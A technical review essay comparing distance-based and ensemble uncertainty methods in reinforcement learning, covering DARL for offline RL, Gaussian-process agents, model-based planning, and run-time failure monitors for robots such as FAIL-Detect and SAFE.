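In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of earlier actions and can't try anything new. The usual remedy for overestimates is to lower the value of actions that differ from those in the record. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *DARL*, base the size of this reduction on distance:

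1. Pass every recorded pair of state and action through a two-layer network with random weights and spectral normalization, which returns fewer than ten features. Store the features in a search tree.
2. For a new pair, find the distance $R$ from its features to the $k$-th nearest stored features. With $l$ features, the uncertainty is $U = l \ln R$.
3. Train several value networks that each predict a range of possible returns instead of a single average. Pool their predictions for the new pair and sort them.
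4. Drop the highest predictions, and drop more of them when $U$ is high. Use the rest to compute the training target.

Suppose the pooled predictions are the whole numbers from 0 to 9. If the action is familiar and the algorithm drops only the highest prediction, the rest average 4. If the action is unfamiliar and it drops the five highest, the rest average 2.

The random network's weights never change, so the stored features stay valid and training can't collapse them. But the network still has to give some different inputs the same features, because its output has fewer dimensions than its input. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot in the tests, the state and action together have 14 dimensions, and the network's output has fewer than ten.

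Zhang and colleagues also argue that their score approximates a penalty with a proven guarantee when values are linear in the features. But the two can disagree. If all the recorded features are at −2 and 2, the penalty is zero at 0, because a linear function through the origin has a known value there, but the nearest-neighbour distance is larger at 0 than at the recorded points.

In a one-dimensional world where the recorded actions cluster around −1 and 1, an ensemble recognised unfamiliar states but misjudged unfamiliar actions, while DARL's uncertainty was low near the data and high between the clusters. When noise was added to Hopper's recorded actions, the ensemble failed to detect small changes, whereas DARL responded at a noise scale of 0.1. This second comparison divides each score by its value at the smallest noise level. DARL's score is a logarithm, so the ratio depends on the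 units of distance, and AUROC would have been a fairer measure.

The next table shows average returns in D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "replay" data come from all of its training up to that point. UWAC uses MC dropout to reduce the influence of uncertain actions, TD3BC keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, and CQL lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions.

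| Data | UWAC | TD3BC | CQL | DARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 43.7 | 48.8 | 46.9 | 69.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 52.6 | 58.5 | 61.9 | 63.7 |
| Hopper, replay | 31.1 | 60.3 | 86.3 | 96.7 |
| Hopper, expert | 111.0 | 110.1 | 106.5 | 108.0 |
| Walker, replay | 27.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 | 99.4 |

DARL had the highest average on 12 of the benchmark's 15 datasets for these three robots. It was far ahead on only one of eight harder tasks with a simulated hand, twirling a pen after training on human data (70.4 against 55.8 for CQL).

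These results don't show that distance is better than ensemble disagreement. The return tables include no method that penalizes disagreement, and DARL itself trains several value networks. Zhang and colleagues found that varying the number of dropped predictions mattered on datasets where a simpler version had not already reached expert level. A direct comparison would use disagreement to set that number and leave the rest of DARL unchanged.

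A distance penalty can also make a policy too cautious. *Distance-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that value networks are accurate inside the convex hull of the training data, the region between the data points. In the one-dimensional world, the gap between the two clusters lies inside this region, so a penalty there may rule out actions whose values the network has estimated well. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that excessive pessimism leads to suboptimal policies.

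### A Gaussian process inside a learning agent

In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) compared a distance-based method with an ensemble. They added uncertainty estimates to DQN, a standard value-based agent. One version used deep kernel learning, with a separate Gaussian process for each action and 80 inducing points, and another used an ensemble of 80 networks. The tasks were three small simulations: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft.

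To test detection, they replaced every state with random noise and measured the AUROC of the epistemic uncertainty over ten episodes, for 20 saved versions of each agent and five random seeds. Deep kernel learning and PostNet, a density-based method, detected the noise very well, while the ensemble and MC dropout did poorly. The scores appear only in plots.

The noise should have been easy to detect. In the pole task, an episode ends once the pole leans more than 15 degrees, and about 79% of the random states exceed that angle. Passing the test is therefore little evidence that a method can detect subtler changes, but failing it is strong evidence against an ensemble. In a second test, deep kernel learning and PostNet also became more uncertain as the researchers distorted real states more strongly. Distorted actions were harder for every method to detect. If a motor weakens, for example,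 the first states still look normal, so a score based on the state can't change until the robot's movements go wrong.

Only PostNet became more certain as the agent gained experience. The ensemble and deep kernel learning did not, so a threshold that suits a deep kernel agent at one point in training may be wrong later.

Charpentier and colleagues also prove that the Gaussian process returns to its prior variance as a state grows without limit in almost any direction. The proof assumes that the network's output features are linearly independent functions of the state in each linear region. This assumption can't hold in their experiments, where the network computes 64 features from states of four to eight numbers, but a weaker one would be enough. The result doesn't rule out feature collapse. In the toy case, the feature $x_1$ grows without limit along the line from the origin through (2,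 50), as the theorem requires, but its value at (2, 50) still matches class B.

### Other causes of a higher return

A value network can also lose feature rank during training, meaning that its features vary in fewer independent directions. Aviral Kumar and colleagues reported this in 2020 for networks that train on targets computed from their own estimates, and performance usually fell as well. Suppose the only reward in a maze is 1 at the end, and the discount factor is 0.99. The value of a state $t$ steps from the end is $0.99^t$, so a single feature is enough to represent the value. Two states in different parts of the maze, both 20 steps from the end, can then have the same features. If the agent has visited only one of them, a distance-based uncertainty score computed from these features will be low for the other as well.

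DARL avoids this because its distances come from a separate random network. Deep kernel learning can have the problem because it measures distance in trained features. However, the random network can't learn which differences matter. That may be acceptable when a state consists of a few joint angles and speeds, but with camera images its distances would have the same problems as pixel distance.

Spectral normalization of the value network also changes how training proceeds, and this effect doesn't depend on measuring distance. Suppose the network computes $Q = wx$, the current state has $x = 1$, the next has $x = 2$, and there is no reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $1.98w$, always larger than the current estimate $w$. If each update moves $w$ a tenth of the way to the target, $w$ grows more than 10,000-fold in 100 updates, although the true value is zero. A bound of 1 on $w$ stops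 this growth.

In 2021, Florin Gogianu and colleagues found that applying spectral normalization to one layer of an agent's network raised its scores on Atari games, and that rescaling the weight updates alone recovered most of the gain. A higher return after adding spectral normalization therefore isn't evidence of better uncertainty estimates. Researchers need to compare against an agent that has the same normalized network but ignores the uncertainty estimate when it trains and acts. DARL doesn't have this problem, since it normalizes only the random network.

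### Planning with a learned model

Some agents learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. A planner then uses the model to simulate many sequences of actions and chooses the one with the best predicted result. Like the maximum over values, this search favours sequences whose results the model overestimates. Errors also compound, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. If every step multiplies an error by 1.2, the error is about 38 times as large after 20 steps.

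The standard safeguard is an ensemble. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) trains several networks, each on records drawn at random with replacement from the original data. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) still uses such an ensemble but combines its $K$ predictions into one Gaussian, so the planner doesn't have to sample different members. If member $k$ predicts a mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, the combined covariance is

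$$\bar\Sigma = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Sigma_k + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^\top$$

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty, such as wheel slip, and the second is disagreement between the models. Suppose two models predict that a robot will stop after 1.0 and 1.4 metres, each with a variance of 0.01. The combined mean is 1.2 and the variance is 0.05. If a wall stands at 1.5 metres and the controller requires a margin of two standard deviations, it rejects the action, because the mean plus the margin is about 1.65 metres. If both models had predicted 1.2, the mean plus the margin would be 1.4 metres and the controller would allow the action.

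*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) measured how much an ensemble helps on simulated control tasks. When the models predicted only a single next state, an ensemble clearly helped only on the task of catching a ball in a cup, where it doubled the reward. Elsewhere the paper says that ensembles significantly outperformed a single network on every system except the pole on a cart, which seems to refer to models that also predict noise. Using more than five members added little, and a single network earned less reward but did not fail completely.

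The single network in that comparison was an ordinary one. A Gaussian process dynamics model is a distance-aware alternative. *Planning from Images with Deep Latent Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2020) converts camera images into features and uses Gaussian processes to predict the next features and the reward. The planner passes only the mean prediction to the next step and estimates the reward at each step from five samples around that mean. If the features omit an unfamiliar obstacle, the variance stays low and the planner may steer into the obstacle.

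SNGP could also serve as a dynamics model. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) adapts it to numerical outputs, where the output layer's posterior can be computed exactly, without a Laplace approximation. New data can update this posterior while the feature extractor stays fixed, which would suit an agent that keeps collecting experience. None of these papers compares the reward from planning with a distance-aware model to the reward from planning with an ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses an uncertainty-aware model with real robots.

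A self-driving car must also predict how other vehicles will move. *Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction* (2024) tested SNGP on NuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. With all the training data, SNGP's most likely path was off by 3.60 metres on average, compared with 3.57 for an ordinary network. With half the data, SNGP's error was smaller (3.84 metres, compared with 3.93), and adding prior knowledge lowered it to 3.76. But an ordinary network with transfer learning had the best log loss on half the data (2.80, compared with 2.84 for SNGP with prior knowledge and 2.89 without). These figures measure prediction quality, not whether uncertainty rises in unfamiliar traffic.

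### Monitors that stop a robot

A run-time monitor leaves the policy unchanged and raises an alarm when a run seems to be going wrong. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, a monitor for robots that learn from human demonstrations, which needs data only from successful runs. Its best-performing score, logpZO, is the squared length of a network's output. The network converts familiar observations into approximately Gaussian noise, so the score should be unusually large for unfamiliar ones.

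The alarm threshold has to allow for repeated checks. If a monitor had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, 63% of successful 100-step runs would set off at least one alarm. FAIL-Detect uses a form of conformal prediction to calibrate a separate threshold for each time step from successful runs. A new successful run stays below all of these thresholds with a chosen probability, provided conditions match those of the calibration runs.

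Xu and colleagues tested the monitor on four simulated tasks, with 2,000 runs each, and on a two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills, with only 50 runs per task. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. With the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because a developer would have to choose a score in advance.

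A simpler monitor measured distance to 64 cluster centres in the policy's own image features. It was among the three most accurate methods in 3 of 16 simulated comparisons, while logpZO was in 11. On the robot, the simpler monitor was among the top three in 7 of 12 comparisons. Xu and colleagues did not test ensembles because they require more computation and had performed worse than one of the included methods in earlier work.

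The thresholds set in familiar conditions didn't always work in new ones. When the towel started out crumpled beside an unfamiliar spatula, or had a new colour, they sometimes flagged most runs, including successful ones. Recalibrating on successes in the new conditions helped, but this requires collecting those runs first. Xu and colleagues add that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures.

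Unfamiliarity is an even poorer sign of failure for vision-language-action models, which follow written instructions and can attempt tasks they were not trained on. According to *SAFE* (2025), they succeed at about 30% to 60% of such tasks, so a monitor that stopped every new task would prevent many successes. The paper's detector is a small network trained on the model's last-layer features from both successful and failed runs. The table gives the AUROC for separating failures from successes, averaged over four combinations of model and simulated benchmark.

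| Score | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine distance | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| logpZO, adapted | 0.797 | 0.710 |
| Variance of ten sampled actions | 0.713 | 0.708 |
| SAFE, simple network | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| SAFE, network with memory | 0.823 | 0.770 |

Feature distances did about as well as the trained detector on familiar tasks, but their performance dropped more on new tasks, where Mahalanobis distance fell almost to chance in one combination (0.528). These distances also benefited from data on failed runs, because each score is the distance to successful runs minus the distance to failed ones. A pure novelty score, which doesn't use failed runs, would probably do worse on new tasks.

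The benchmark contains no ensemble of separately trained policies. The closest substitute, sampling ten actions from one policy, made the models 1.5 to 2.2 times slower, while SAFE added less than a millisecond. The paper also tested 13 tasks on a real robot arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task. The simple version of SAFE did best on these tasks, and a nearest-neighbour distance did nearly as well as the version with memory.

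Developers often can't collect failure data, so some newer monitors again do without it. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance to the fine-tuning data, which can catch a robot that moves confidently in an unfamiliar scene. It combines this with a check on whether successive plans agree where they overlap, which can catch a robot that hesitates in a familiar scene. For such consistency checks, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) recommends leaving out noisy or discrete parts of the action and, in fast-changing scenes, comparing plans made closer together in time.

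*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) similarly uses successful runs to set its threshold. In surgery, the response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself, because a robot arm holding tissue may need to keep its grip until a surgeon takes over, whereas one above an empty table can stop.
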